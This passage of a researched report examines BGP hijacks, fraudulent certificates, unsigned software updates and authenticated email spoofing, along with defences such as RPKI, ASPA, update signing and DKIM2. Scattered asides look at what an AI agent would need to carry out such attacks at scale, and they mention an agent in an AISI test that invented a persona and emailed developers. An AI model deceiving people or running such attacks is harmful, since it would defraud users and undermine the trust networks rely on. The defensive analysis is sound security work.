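The authority can't demand a certificate from the site at step 3, because the applicant may not have one yet, so it relies on the network to deliver its request to the right machine. In August, the address for Softaculous was 162.55.80.8, inside the diverted block, so the attacker's server received the request and returned the right value. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority that issues free certificates, then signed a certificate covering 26 Softaculous names. The certificate appeared in public records 33 minutes after the first false announcement.

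Let's Encrypt already had a defence against this. In 2020 it became the first authority to run the check from several places on the internet, and the CA/Browser Forum made the practice compulsory for all authorities in 2025. If a hijack affects only part of the internet, some of the checking points will still reach the real site and fail to find the value. At the time of the attack, Let's Encrypt used one main point and four remote ones, and required the main point and a quorum of the others to find the value.

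The defence works only while the false route stays local. Suppose that the route reaches each of n checking points independently with probability p, and that all of them have to be deceived for the attacker to succeed. The attacker's chance is then

p^n

For a local hijack with p = 0.1, the chance that all five checking points are diverted is one in 100,000. With p = 0.72, the share of measuring points diverted in August, it is 0.72^5 ≈ 0.19, or about one in five, and an applicant who fails can try again. The attacker's real odds were probably better, since Let's Encrypt needed only a quorum and well-connected networks tend to receive the same routes. Madory concludes that the false /24 spread so widely that the attacker controlled the whole quorum. He infers this from the routing data, since neither Softaculous nor Let's Encrypt has published what each checking point saw. Let's Encrypt's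 public list of incidents up to 23 September, kept on its forum, has no entry for the certificate.

In October, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced two more remote points, scheduled for 10 November. It cited protection against route hijacks and a new industry rule, but did not mention Softaculous. From 15 December 2026, the rule will require every authority to use at least five remote points, and those that agree with the main point must span at least two of the world's address registry regions. With seven points in all, the rough calculation above gives 0.72^7 ≈ 0.10, so an attacker with a route this widespread would still succeed about one time in ten even if every point had to agree. A stricter ROA would have helped more, because it would have lowered p.

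### What the certificate logs recorded

Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to logs that anyone can search. Each entry gives the names on the certificate, the issuer and the time. Digests link the entries, so a log's operator can't remove one without detection.

The log entry for the fraudulent certificate is timestamped 21:30:29 on 28 August. A monitoring service watching for Softaculous's names could have raised the alarm that evening, more than eleven hours before Hetzner's first countermeasure. To tell that the certificate was fraudulent, the service would have had to compare the entry with the company's own requests, because a fraudulent certificate from Let's Encrypt looks like a routine renewal. The log also can't show who requested the certificate or which customers later connected to a server that used it. Let's Encrypt has since revoked the certificate, but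 that doesn't help machines that had already installed the update.

Public archives of routing data contained another early sign. Nearly all the measuring points reached the newly routed block of Hetzner's addresses through NexonHost, a small company that had not previously carried Hetzner's traffic. Madory writes that an alert for new routes to Hetzner's addresses might still have looked harmless, because the origin seemed correct.

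A domain's owner can also publish a CAA record listing the authorities that may issue certificates for it. The German hosting company hosting.de recommends both log monitoring and CAA records in *ccTLD-Hijacking bei .gh, .sl und .as*, after attackers took over three country domains and obtained real certificates for Google. A basic CAA record would have stopped the August certificate only if Softaculous had excluded Let's Encrypt and the attacker couldn't also tamper with the lookup of the record.

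### The update nobody had signed

By this stage, Hetzner's genuine signature on the ROA and Let's Encrypt's on the certificate were both helping the attacker. Nobody had signed the update itself. Virtualizor admitted in its report that the update programs "did not yet cryptographically verify update packages". The programs treated a package as genuine if it arrived over a connection to the right domain name.

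That connection was an authenticated channel in the strict sense, but the attacker held the key at the other end.

A signature on the package works differently. The developer makes a key pair and keeps the secret key away from the web server, ideally on a machine with no direct connection to the internet. The public key goes into the update program when the customer first installs it. Dubey (2026), in *Signed Plugin Updates*, describes a typical arrangement for WordPress, a program for running websites. With each release, the developer signs a short file, the manifest, that lists the product, the version and the package's digest. The customer's computer accepts the package only if

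Verify(pk, manifest, s) = true

and

H(package) = the digest in the manifest

where pk is the stored public key, s the signature and H the hash function. In August, the attacker could have sent any package and any manifest, but could not have signed the manifest with Softaculous's secret key. A key pair of the attacker's own would not have helped, because the update program would have gone on using the public key it already had. Neither the false route nor the certificate has any effect on that calculation.

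The customer has to get the public key separately from the connection it is meant to protect. If the program had downloaded the key from files.virtualizor.com with each update, the attacker could have supplied a false key with the false package. Even with a good design, anyone who first installed Virtualizor during the hijack would have had the same problem, because both the program and the key would have come from the attacker.

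As with the minister's note, an attacker on the route could still have blocked a genuine update or resent an old signed one. The version number in the manifest lets the update program refuse the old one.

The program that checks signatures can also fail. APT, which installs software on Debian and Ubuntu, had been checking signatures for many years when developers fixed a serious flaw in it in November 2026, as reported in Linuxiac's *APT 3.3.6 Released with Security Fix for Download Verification Bypass* (2026). According to Digital Matters' *APT Vulnerability CVE-2026-109518* (2026), a hostile download server could substitute its own package, which would then run with full control of the machine. Attackers did not have to break any signature scheme to use the flaw, because it lay in how APT verified its downloads.

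Signed updates were an ordinary precaution by 2026. cPanel's *Download Security* describes how a comparable hosting program checks every file it downloads against a signature, partly to guard against a compromised connection. But according to Dubey, WordPress still installs plugins from outside vendors without checking who made the package. Dubey thinks a vendor can understand the fix in an afternoon and introduce it over a few releases.

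Softaculous has now added signing. On 1 September it released Virtualizor 3.2.9.9, which included a tool for finding the malware. SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* reported that the signing system was not yet finished. Customers therefore had to trust the connection again to download the release. By October, according to Antipov, the developers were signing both the packages and the replies their servers send to customers' software.

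### Customer logins

Package signatures would not have protected a customer who visited the Softaculous website during the hijack. A browser checks that the certificate matches the name in the address bar and comes from an authority on its trust list, but it normally holds no separate key for the company. The attacker's certificate passed these checks, so the attacker could have received anything the customer typed and supplied anything the customer read.

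Softaculous told people who had logged in during those 33 hours to change their passwords, including on other sites where they had used the same one. It cancelled login sessions from the period and advised customers to replace their API keys, the codes that let one program control another. Outside payment firms handle its card transactions, but it still suggested that anyone who had entered card details check their statements. Customers visiting the site had seen no warning, so their protection depended mainly on the hijacked route not spreading and on Let's Encrypt not issuing the hijacker a certificate.

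### The KLAYswap and Celer Bridge hijacks

Two hijacks in 2022 had exposed the same weaknesses. In the attack on KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, the attacker diverted traffic, used the diversion to get a valid certificate and then sent visitors malicious code over an encrypted connection. Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton, whom Madory quotes, stressed that the companies involved had used TLS properly. The attack exploited "the false trust that TLS places in the routing infrastructure".

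The hijack of Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency, was closer to the August case in its routing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosted the service. Its ROAs allowed several origins and any block size from a /10, with about four million addresses, down to a /24. As in August, the hijacker forged the origin, and the route counted as valid. Madory recommended at the time that operators set each ROA to match the route they announce, and AWS now does so. Hetzner made the same change four years later, after its own address space was hijacked.

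In 2022 the attackers deceived people visiting websites. A signed update system would not have helped those visitors, for the same reason it would not have protected Softaculous's customers at the login page. The Virtualizor attack reached further into its victims' systems because update programs install software without a person looking at it. That automation also made the attack easier to prevent, because a program can check a signature every time without relying on anyone to notice something odd.

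### What an AI system would have needed

An AI agent with an ordinary internet connection, like the ones in AISI's test, cannot announce routes. It would need control of a network's router, or an account with a provider that accepts customers' route announcements without filtering them. Madory raises these two possibilities for NexonHost. An agent that an operator had put in charge of its routers would already have the access, and the false route in August was a single announcement with one forged number.

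The later steps required little persuasion, because Let's Encrypt's check is automatic, as are many update programs. No one like Demir read the Virtualizor package on its way in, so an AI system's skill at deceiving people would have made little difference to whether the update went through. That skill would have been of little use against a signature check either. To get past one, an AI system that controlled the route would have had to steal the secret key, find a flaw in the program that does the checking or break the signature scheme itself, just as a human attacker would.

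## The forged customer behind the LACNIC route hijacks of July 2025

Nobody has established how the attacker in the Virtualizer case became able to announce routes. In a series of hijacks thirteen months earlier, an attacker applied for a connection in another company's name, and a large carrier provided it. One victim was LACNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean. The first sign of the hijacks was that someone's email did not arrive.

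### Mail that a server accepted and nobody received

According to APNIC, which investigated with LACNIC, a user reported being unable to send email. A server had accepted the messages, but they never reached the recipient. It was late in the evening and the problem looked like a routine fault, so the team planned to investigate the next day. They then found that unauthorized networks were announcing part of LACNIC's own address space.

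One hijack lasted about 20 minutes on the evening of 9 July 2025, another about 15 minutes the following evening, and the last about 5 minutes on the morning of 12 July. The investigators thought the attacker was testing how far false routes would spread. They traced some of the attacker's machines, including a mail server, a web server and a third machine that may have been a scanning tool. Neither registry has said whether the attacker's mail server received the missing messages.

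It is also unclear how much traffic the attacker diverted. APNIC's account first describes the false routes as reaching only a small part of the internet, and later as having spread widely.

In effect, the hijacks suppressed people's email. The sender had no reason to think a message had gone astray, since a mail server that accepts a message normally takes responsibility for delivering it. The recipient did not know to expect one. The problem came to light only when someone complained to the helpdesk.

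As with the minister's note, encryption and a signature could have stopped the attacker from reading these messages or secretly changing them. The attacker could still have delayed or deleted them, and could have seen who was writing to whom.

Most mail servers encrypt their connections to one another when they can, but deliver a message even if the receiving machine has no valid certificate. A server that required one would hold the message and keep retrying, usually for several days, so a 20-minute hijack would only delay delivery. This protection fails if the hijacker also obtains a certificate, as the attacker did in August 2026.

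### A connection in a small provider's name

The false routes ran through a network whose number came from Indonesia's national registry. LACNIC alerted APNIC, which asked the Indonesian registry to investigate. The number belonged to a small internet provider, which at first came under suspicion but turned out to be uninvolved in the hijacks. The registries' speakers later apologised to it in public.

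Sanjaya and Martinez (2026) report in *RPKI vs Social Engineering Attack* that someone posing as the company asked a multinational carrier for a connection for the company's network number, using forged documents on its letterhead and a domain name that resembled its own. APNIC says the carrier connected the applicant without validating the company's identity or who owned the domain.

The attacker then announced other organisations' addresses, giving their real network numbers as the origin and the small provider's number as the next step in the path. To other networks, LACNIC appeared to be buying its connection from a small company in Indonesia. Because the origin was correct, the routes passed route origin validation (ROV). APNIC attributes their spread partly to loose maximum lengths, which made smaller blocks count as valid. That fits better than its other explanation, the patchy use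 of ROV, because a route that passes the check would pass it everywhere.

The carrier ended the service when the real company reported the fraud. To prevent a repeat, APNIC advises providers to compare applications with registry records, phone the contact registered there, check the age of the applicant's domain and refuse letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge. The phone call is probably the most useful check, because the number comes from the registry rather than the applicant.

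No published account suggests that an AI system was involved. But unlike the later steps of the Virtualizor attack, this one depended on persuading somebody, and a language model could write the letter and keep up the correspondence. The agent that invented Lena Brandt had already done something similar. An AI system could also apply to many carriers at once and would need only one to be careless. A more convincing letter would not help if the carrier called the real company.

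### Publishing a list of providers

Two technologies let networks check more of a route than its origin. With Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a network publishes a signed list of the providers it buys connections from. *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (Snijders, Azimov and colleagues, 2026), which is still a draft standard, defines this record.

A router that checks ASPA looks at each pair of neighbouring networks on the path, starting from the origin. If network a passed the route to network b, the pair gets one of three results:

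- Provider: a has published a list, and b is on it.
- Not provider: a has published a list, and b is not on it.
- No attestation: a has published no list.

When a route arrives from a customer or from a peer (a network that exchanges traffic on equal terms), every earlier step should have gone from a customer up to its provider. Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, explains that a single "not provider" result makes such a route invalid. The route is valid only if every pair is "provider". Otherwise its status is unknown, and the router does not reject it. The check is looser for a route from a provider, because that route may properly have gone up through several providers and back down.

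In July 2025 the false path ran from LACNIC to the small provider to the carrier. If LACNIC had published its list, the small provider would not have been on it, and the carrier could have rejected the route. If the small provider had published a list containing only its local supplier, the carrier's peers could have rejected the route, no matter which victim the attacker named as the origin. Before opening the connection, the carrier could also have asked the applicant to add the carrier to that list, which only someone with control of the company's registry account could have done.

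Neither company had a convenient way to publish such a list at the time. Three of the five regional registries, including APNIC, have added support for these lists since November 2025 (APNIC, 2026). LACNIC had not done so by July 2026, though APNIC expected all five to support them by the end of the year.

### Signing the path

BGPsec goes further. Each network signs the route as it passes it on, and the signature covers the name of the network that is to receive it. In simplified form, network i computes

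s(i) = Sign(sk(i), block, path so far, i+1)

where sk(i) is its secret key and i+1 is the next network. The attacker in July could not have invented the link from LACNIC to the small provider, because LACNIC would have had to sign a route addressed to that provider. ASPA records can only show that a path is plausible. A full set of BGPsec signatures shows that each network on the path really did pass the route to the next.

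BGPsec became a standard in 2017, but Furuness, Morris and colleagues found no real-world deployment in *Securing BGP ASAP*. Signing and checking routes takes a lot of computation, and the benefit is small until nearly every network takes part. A network that uses BGPsec must still accept unsigned routes to stay connected to networks that don't use it, so an attacker can leave the signatures off. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) had already concluded that signed paths would add only "meagre" security beyond what origin checks provide, under the routing policies operators were likely to choose.

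### How well ASPA works when few networks use it

Furuness and colleagues simulated attacks on a map of the internet's networks from April 2024. For each setting they ran 1,000 trials with random victims and attackers, and counted the networks whose traffic reached the attacker. An attacker that put the real origin at the end of the path and its own number next to it drew traffic from about 30% of networks. Wider use of ROV did not change this figure.

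ASPA reduced the attacker's share considerably, even when none of the largest carriers used it. Two earlier studies had found it ineffective without them. Furuness and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to method, because one of those studies assumed that only the victim published a list and looked at about 500 networks in Japan. But when only networks at the edge of the internet adopted ASPA, it did barely better than ROV alone. These networks receive false routes mostly from their own providers, where the check is weakest.

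Because the lists are public, attackers can also construct a false path that agrees with all of them by including a real provider that has not published one. This makes the path longer and therefore less attractive to other networks. In the simulations, this method became more effective than the simpler one at around 20% adoption, then weakened as adoption rose, and failed once every network took part. Ten attacking networks working together did much better than one, which matters if an AI system can obtain connections under ten names.

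Some of the simulations' assumptions favored ASPA. Every victim had published a list, every network applied ROV, and every network that published a list also checked other networks' lists. In practice, publishing lists has been much more common than checking them.

ASPA also depends on routers recording the path accurately. In *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, Herdes, Walters and Zhang analysed hijacks from 2026 in which the attacker seems to have left its own number out of the path. If only the real origin remains, the path contains no false link for ASPA to detect. A router can prevent this by checking that the most recent number on the path belongs to the neighbour that sent the route. When Herdes and colleagues sent malformed test routes to 14 of the largest carriers, seven accepted them.

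Another simple filter might have stopped the July hijacks. A provider can refuse any route from a small customer if the path contains a number other than the customer's own. Furuness and colleagues found that this completely stopped attacks from the edge of the internet if every provider did it. The filter needs no cryptography, but it doesn't work for customers that legitimately carry traffic for other networks, and an attacker can look for a provider that hasn't set it up.

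### How many networks take part

Route origin authorizations (ROAs) and ASPA both belong to RPKI, the system of signed routing records. According to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), 70.3% of the address blocks in use on 28 September 2026 had a valid ROA. Much of the rise in coverage came from China, where the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes went from 3.7% to 83.0% in a year.

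Estimates of how many networks reject invalid routes vary with the method. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, combined three sets of measurements from March 2025 and found that 7,275 of 77,600 networks did so. APNIC (2026) reported a worldwide average of 26.6% in February 2026. ASPA is much less common but growing fast. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) put it at about 0.5% of networks, and Zhang counted 4,136 networks with an ASPA record by 16 November.

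| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocks with a valid ROA | 54.0% (September 2025) | 70.3% (September 2026) |
| IPv4 addresses in valid routes | 53.1% (September 2025) | 65.0% (September 2026) |
| Networks that reject invalid routes | No comparable figure | About 9% (March 2025) |
| Networks with an ASPA record | About 0.5% (start of 2026) | About 5% (November 2026) |

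The last percentage is accurate only if the number of networks has hardly changed since March 2025. It is also a poor measure of protection, because APNIC observed in July that few networks were checking the records. Nine of the 15 networks that customers most often list as their provider had published no list of their own.

The 9% for ROV understates its effect, because the networks that check include many of the largest carriers. IPinfo found that a typical valid route reached 596 public measuring points and a typical invalid one reached two. ROV therefore works well against the false routes it can recognise, which gives attackers an incentive to use other kinds. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes two networks that began in June by announcing Chinese carriers' addresses under a false origin. From 19 July they kept the real origin and invented the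 provider next to it, as in the LACNIC case. At one point they were doing this with 1,294 of China Mobile's address blocks.

### Why networks hold back

Publishing a ROA protects a network's own addresses at little risk, whereas rejecting invalid routes mostly protects other people's addresses and draws complaints from the network's own customers if something stops working. In *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025), researchers wrote to networks involved in 220 suspected hijacks and received ten confirmations. All the victims had published ROAs, but these did not help where other networks did not check routes against them.

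The fear of cutting off real traffic is reasonable. CableLabs' *Exploring the Hidden Causes and Security Risks of RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* (2026) reports that more than 6,000 blocks counted as invalid on any given day between January 2023 and July 2024. Many had been leased to companies by owners who had not updated the ROA. About 3% of the invalid blocks were unreachable from at least one place, and traffic to 18.5% took an unintended route, sometimes bypassing the security service meant to inspect it. More than 80% of the invalid blocks that two monitoring systems had flagged as hijacks were harmless mistakes, so operators have good reason to doubt such alerts.

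Routers need new software to check ASPA records. Some open-source routing programs support these checks well, but in July 2026 several commercial manufacturers were still working on support.

Networks also have to keep accepting routes that no ROA covers. LACNIC's version of the case study listed this among the reasons the July hijacks spread. Job Snijders, one of the engineers behind the ASPA draft, objected in a comment on APNIC's version. He pointed out that if networks refused uncovered routes and a registry then lost its ROAs by mistake, nobody could reach anything. But as long as networks accept these routes, an attacker can target addresses that nobody has signed for.

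Indonesia overcame some of these obstacles by acting collectively. ROA coverage of domestic routes rose from under 1% in 2021 to about 90%, and the national internet exchange, where nearly 800 networks connect, then began dropping invalid routes. Operators with faulty records had to correct them to keep their traffic flowing. These measures did not protect the small Indonesian provider in July because the fraud took place at a multinational carrier's sales desk.

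### Hijacks that partial checking hides

Rejecting a false route does not always keep traffic away from it. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) gives an example from February 2025. SingNet, a Singaporean provider, announced a block of 65,536 addresses, and a network in another country wrongly announced 256 of them. SEACOM, a carrier that applied ROV, dropped the false route and kept the real one. But SEACOM's traffic to Singapore passed through another carrier, Sparkle, which did not apply ROV and had accepted the false route. Sparkle sent SEACOM's traffic for those 256 addresses to the wrong network, while SEACOM's own routing table looked normal.

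This was probably a mistake and not an attack. Sparkle began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

Chen and colleagues estimated how often this could happen by computing routes between all 77,600 networks. For a randomly chosen victim, target and hijacker, a false announcement of a smaller block had a 14.1% chance of diverting the victim's traffic without the victim seeing the false route. The chance of a hijack the victim could see was 41.9%, compared with nearly 99% if no network had applied ROV. Partial use of ROV had cut the total risk from about 99% to 56%, but a quarter of the remaining hijacks were invisible to the victim. Chen and colleagues expect the hidden share of the risk to fall as more networks apply ROV, and think the decline may already have begun.

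### Government proposals

In June 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024) proposed requiring broadband providers to write confidential plans for securing their routes. The plans would cover the use of RPKI, and nine of the largest providers would also file data every quarter. Morris and Polk (2024) had warned in April, in *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security*, that regulating routing security could have a "catastrophic impact" on the internet worldwide.

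The proposal had a weak legal basis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC proposes secure routing plans for providers* (2024) explains that the FCC relied mainly on its recent decision to class broadband as a telecommunications service. A federal appeals court set that decision aside in January 2025. Even if the plans had been compulsory, the carrier could have checked every ROA and still connected the impostor in July, because its mistake was accepting a letterhead as proof of identity.

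## Spoofed email that passed authentication

Anyone used to be able to type any address into the "From" line of an email, and the recipient's mail program would display it. Most large mail providers now run three checks (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) that make this much harder. In two public cases, from 2024 and 2025, deceptive emails passed all three and reached people under the names of companies they knew.

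### Three checks on one email

All three checks depend on the domain name system (DNS), a public directory where domain owners publish their settings. Suppose the minister sends the note about the amendment from an address at ministry.example. The note carries two sender addresses. The colleague sees the one in the "From" line. The other is the return address, which servers use to report failed deliveries and people rarely look at.

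The colleague's mail provider then does the following:

1. For SPF (Sender Policy Framework), it takes the domain in the return address and looks up the list of servers that may send mail for that domain. The check passes if the machine delivering the note is on the list.
2. For DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), it looks for a signature that the ministry's mail server made with the domain's secret key. The signature covers the text and selected header lines, such as the subject. The provider fetches the public key from the DNS and runs Verify.
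3. For DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance), it compares the domains from the first two steps with the one in the "From" line.

The comparison is necessary because swindlers can register a domain of their own, publish a server list for it and sign their mail. Such mail passes SPF and DKIM under the swindler's domain, whatever the "From" line shows. The current rules are in Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In short form, a message passes DMARC if

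(SPF passes and S ≈ F) or (DKIM passes and K ≈ F)

Here F is the domain in the "From" line, S is the domain that SPF checked, and K is the domain that signed the message. The sign ≈ means that two domains belong to the same organisation, so news.ministry.example matches ministry.example. Domain owners can require an exact match, but few do.

| What happens to the note | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
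| The ministry sends it directly | Passes for the ministry | Passes for the ministry | Passes |
| Another server forwards it unchanged | Usually fails | Passes for the ministry | Passes |
| A mailing list adds a footer and re-sends it | Passes for the list | Fails for the ministry | Fails |
| A stranger forges it from their own domain | Passes for the stranger | Passes for the stranger | Fails |

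The domain's owner can also publish a policy for mail that fails. "None" means the owner has expressed no preference, "quarantine" is a request that receivers treat the mail as suspicious, and "reject" is a request that they refuse it.

A pass means the owner of ministry.example authorised the use of that domain. It doesn't confirm the part of the address before the @ sign, so it can't distinguish the minister from a clerk whose software lets them send under the minister's address. The CERT Coordination Center, an American security centre, warned of a weakness of this kind, caused by ambiguous "From" lines, in *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (2025).

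DMARC also does not detect lookalike domains or verify the free-text name that mail programs show beside an address. The AI agent in AISI's test emailed developers from accounts it controlled, so it did not need to defeat any of these checks.

### EchoSpoofing

Guardio Labs' *EchoSpoofing* (2024) describes an email offering a deal to Disney+ customers. The sender's address was at the real disney.com, and the recipient's mail program showed the Disney logo next to it. The link led to a fake quiz, then to a payment page that listed recurring charges in tiny print. The email passed Gmail's SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks. Because it was signed with a genuine Disney key, the obvious suspicion was that someone had stolen the key.

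Disney had entrusted its signing key to Proofpoint, an email security company that protects 87 of the Fortune 100 companies, according to Guardio Labs. Proofpoint's servers inspect customers' outgoing mail, sign it with the customer's key and pass it on. Many of these customers use Microsoft's hosted email. By default, Proofpoint's servers accepted mail from Microsoft's servers without checking which Microsoft customer had sent it. A spammer with Microsoft accounts could therefore get Proofpoint to sign forged mail as Disney's without stealing the key.

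The authorised signer made the signature, so it wasn't a forgery under the 1988 definition from Goldwasser and colleagues. The mistake was in an identity check between two companies' servers, where no recipient could have seen it.

Guardio Labs estimates that the campaign sent about 3 million emails a day from January 2024, with peaks of 14 million. Five months at the average rate would total about 450 million. The emails also used the names of IBM, Nike, Best Buy and Coca-Cola. Proofpoint noticed the activity in late March, before Guardio Labs contacted it in May. Proofpoint attributed the campaign to "one spam actor", according to ITPro's *A flaw in Proofpoint’s anti-phishing platform allowed a hacker to send millions*. Vumetric's *Proofpoint phishing palaver plagues millions with 'perfectly spoofed' emails* (2024) quotes Proofpoint's statement that the problem exposed no customer data.

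Customers could already block the forged mail with their own rules, but they had to write and maintain these by hand, and Guardio Labs says most did not know about the problem. Proofpoint contacted the affected customers and then changed the product. Microsoft's servers label each outgoing email with the account it came from, and Proofpoint's customers can now list the accounts whose mail they accept. The new setup screen includes a prompt for this list and an explanation of the risk.

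The label isn't a signature, and Microsoft has not officially documented it. Guardio Labs tried to get a false label through and failed, so the fix seems sound as long as Microsoft keeps adding labels in the same way. It would be safer if Disney's own mail system signed each message first and Proofpoint refused any message without that signature. Proofpoint also reported the spammer's accounts to Microsoft, but the accounts were still active more than seven months after the campaign began.

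The spammer used commercial bulk-mail software on rented servers. The skilled part was finding companies with the weak setting. The spammer tested each company with a few messages, saved the ones that worked and kept switching between them to avoid attention. An AI agent could do this for thousands of companies. It could also write a different email to each recipient, which would make the campaign harder to recognise from repeated text. Neither ability would have helped once Proofpoint checked the sending account.

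### The Google message that went to the wrong people

On 16 April 2025, Nick Johnson, the founder and lead developer of Ethereum Name Service, posted on the social network X about an "extremely sophisticated phishing attack". He had received an email from no-reply@accounts.google.com. According to Android Authority, the email carried a signature from accounts.google.com, and Gmail showed no warning. The email linked to a fake support page on Google Sites, a service that lets anyone build a page at a google.com address.

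The email security company EasyDMARC had begun examining a similar message five days earlier, after a worried friend of its chief executive phoned him about it. The message claimed that law enforcement had subpoenaed the contents of the friend's Google account, according to EasyDMARC's *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack* (2025).

Google had sent the email, though not to the victims. When a user connects an outside application to a Google account, Google sends an automatic notice, which at the time included the application's name. The attacker entered a paragraph of false legal warning as the name. Google's systems put this text into the notice, signed the notice and delivered it to a mailbox owned by the attacker, who forwarded it to the victims.

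The signature remained valid because DKIM signs the message but not the delivery address, which mail servers pass along separately. The same signed message is therefore valid in any mailbox. SPF passed only for the forwarding company's domain, which didn't match Google's, but DMARC needs only one of the two to match, and the DKIM signature did.

Google first declined to act, then agreed to a fix, according to *Google Spoofed Via DKIM Replay Attack and OAuth Infrastructure Flaw Exploit* (Apostol, 2025). The fix restricts what developers can enter as an application's name. In *Google restricts app-name parameters in response to ‘sophisticated’ phishing attack* (IT Brew, 2025), a Google spokesperson called the attack "targeted" and did not say how many people received the email. The spokesperson advised people to use two-factor authentication and passkeys, which make a stolen password less useful.

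This repair stops outsiders from putting their own paragraphs into that one notice, but it does not prevent re-sending. In August 2025, EasyDMARC was still warning of other gaps that attackers could use in a similar way. *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023) had already described the re-sending problem, and Chuang worked at Google.

EasyDMARC advises high-risk domains to change their DKIM keys at least every 30 days. Once the owner removes an old public key from the DNS, nobody can verify signatures made with it, so a saved message stops passing DKIM. This would not stop an attacker who re-sends the message the same afternoon. Receivers also cannot distrust all mail that has taken a long route, because ordinary forwarding produces long routes too.

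An AI system could look for other text fields like Google's, where a company signs words that outsiders supply. Many automated emails include such words, for example in a personal note on an invitation or a comment on an invoice. The company's signature is valid in each case, but the reader cannot tell which words the company wrote.

### When honest mail fails the checks

A domain owner can publish a DMARC record without asking email providers to block forgeries. Gmail's record of the fake Disney email shows that Disney's policy at the time was "none". This made no difference to that email, which passed, but it meant that Disney was not asking providers to block cruder forgeries that failed.

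Domain owners have good reason to delay a "reject" policy, because it can block their own legitimate mail. A ministry may have forgotten that an outside firm sends its newsletter, or that an old booking system still emails visitors. If these senders use the ministry's address in the "From" line but their own return address and signature, their mail fails DMARC. To help owners find such senders, DMARC provides for daily reports in which receivers list the servers that send mail under a domain. For domains whose staff might post to mailing lists, the IETF recommends at least a month of reports under "none" and an equally long period under "quarantine" before any move to "reject".

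Domain owners can also avoid failures by making their SPF lists too broad. The IETF notes that many lists cover very large ranges of servers. Disney's included Microsoft's shared mail servers, which also send mail for many other organisations.

Forwarding usually makes genuine mail fail the SPF check. If a graduate gives the bank an alumni address that forwards to a private mailbox, the bank's mail arrives from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's SPF list. Only the bank's DKIM signature can then produce a pass, so the standard forbids domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone.

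Mailing lists cause the most trouble, because they often add a footer or a subject-line tag, and either can break the signature. If a subscriber's provider then refuses the message, the list software may treat the subscriber's address as dead and remove it, so one sender's strict policy can cut other people off from the list. The IETF says that domains whose users might post to lists should not publish "reject", but concedes that this advice is unlikely to change what organisations do. List operators have adapted by replacing the author's address with the list's own, which lets the mail pass authentication but means the "From" line no longer shows who wrote it.

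A "reject" policy is also only a request. Under the standard, receivers should not refuse mail because of the policy alone, and should treat a failing message as suspicious if they know nothing more about it. Many refuse it anyway, while others let too much through. Microsoft has described phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the recipient's organisation. They failed SPF and DMARC but were delivered because of how the organisation had set up its mail.

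For eleven years DMARC was not a formal standard, and Misle (2026) describes its adoption in that period as optional to some degree. The strongest pressure to adopt it came from Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, which set authentication requirements for anyone sending bulk mail to their users. A DMARC policy of "none" satisfies those requirements, so they encourage domains to publish a record but don't require them to ask receivers to reject mail that fails authentication.

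Stricter checks on unknown senders seem to have made careless trusted senders more useful to attackers. Guardio Labs thinks Gmail's new requirements would have sent the EchoSpoofing emails to spam if they had come straight from the spammer's own servers. Passing them through Microsoft and Proofpoint gave them the reputation of both companies.

### DKIM2 and the missing envelope

Engineers at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail are working on a successor to DKIM that would sign the envelope as well. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, propose that each server that takes responsibility for a message add its own signature. Simplified, the signature at step i is

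s(i) = Sign(sk(i), digests, earlier signatures, from(i), to(i), time(i))

where sk(i) is the secret key of the domain that signs at that step, and from(i) and to(i) are the return address and delivery address on the envelope. The receiving server checks that to(i) in the newest signature is the address it has been asked to deliver to. It also checks that each step follows from the one before, so that the domain which received the message at one step is the domain that sent it on at the next.

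The proposal also handles mailing lists, by requiring any server that changes a message to include instructions for undoing the change. The receiver can then rebuild the earlier version and verify the original signature on it. A footer added by a list would no longer stop that signature from verifying, and a reader's software could show exactly what the list had added. If an AI system on a mail gateway reworded the minister's note, it would have to disclose the old wording or declare that it could not be restored, in which case the message would not count as fully verified. If the system did neither, the digests would not match.

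In the 2025 case, Google's signature would have named the attacker's mailbox as the destination, so the attacker could not have sent the message straight to Johnson. But because the attacker owned the mailbox's domain, they could have forwarded the message with an extra signature from that domain. The email would still have verified as Google's, but the signed record would have included the attacker's domain, which Johnson's provider could have treated as a reason to distrust the message.

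Clayton and colleagues also want servers to mark a message when they send copies to several addresses. A large provider that receives thousands of identical copies without the mark can suspect an attack. The researchers acknowledge that counting copies doesn't help a system that receives only one, so a small, targeted campaign would be more likely to succeed than a mass mailing.

DKIM2 would not have prevented EchoSpoofing. Disney had authorized Proofpoint's servers to sign its email, so they could have added the first DKIM2 signature to a forged email, just as they signed forged emails under DKIM.

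The draft does cover the case where a signature scheme is broken. A sender can attach two signatures made with different algorithms and require both to pass, so an attacker, human or AI, would need to defeat both.

DKIM2 was still unfinished in late 2026. The core document was at version 04 in early July and reached version 09 on 1 November. PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* noted in August that mailbox providers had not deployed DKIM2. The companion document on DNS records was also still changing, according to Suped's *IETF publishes first working group draft for DKIM2 DNS records* (2026).

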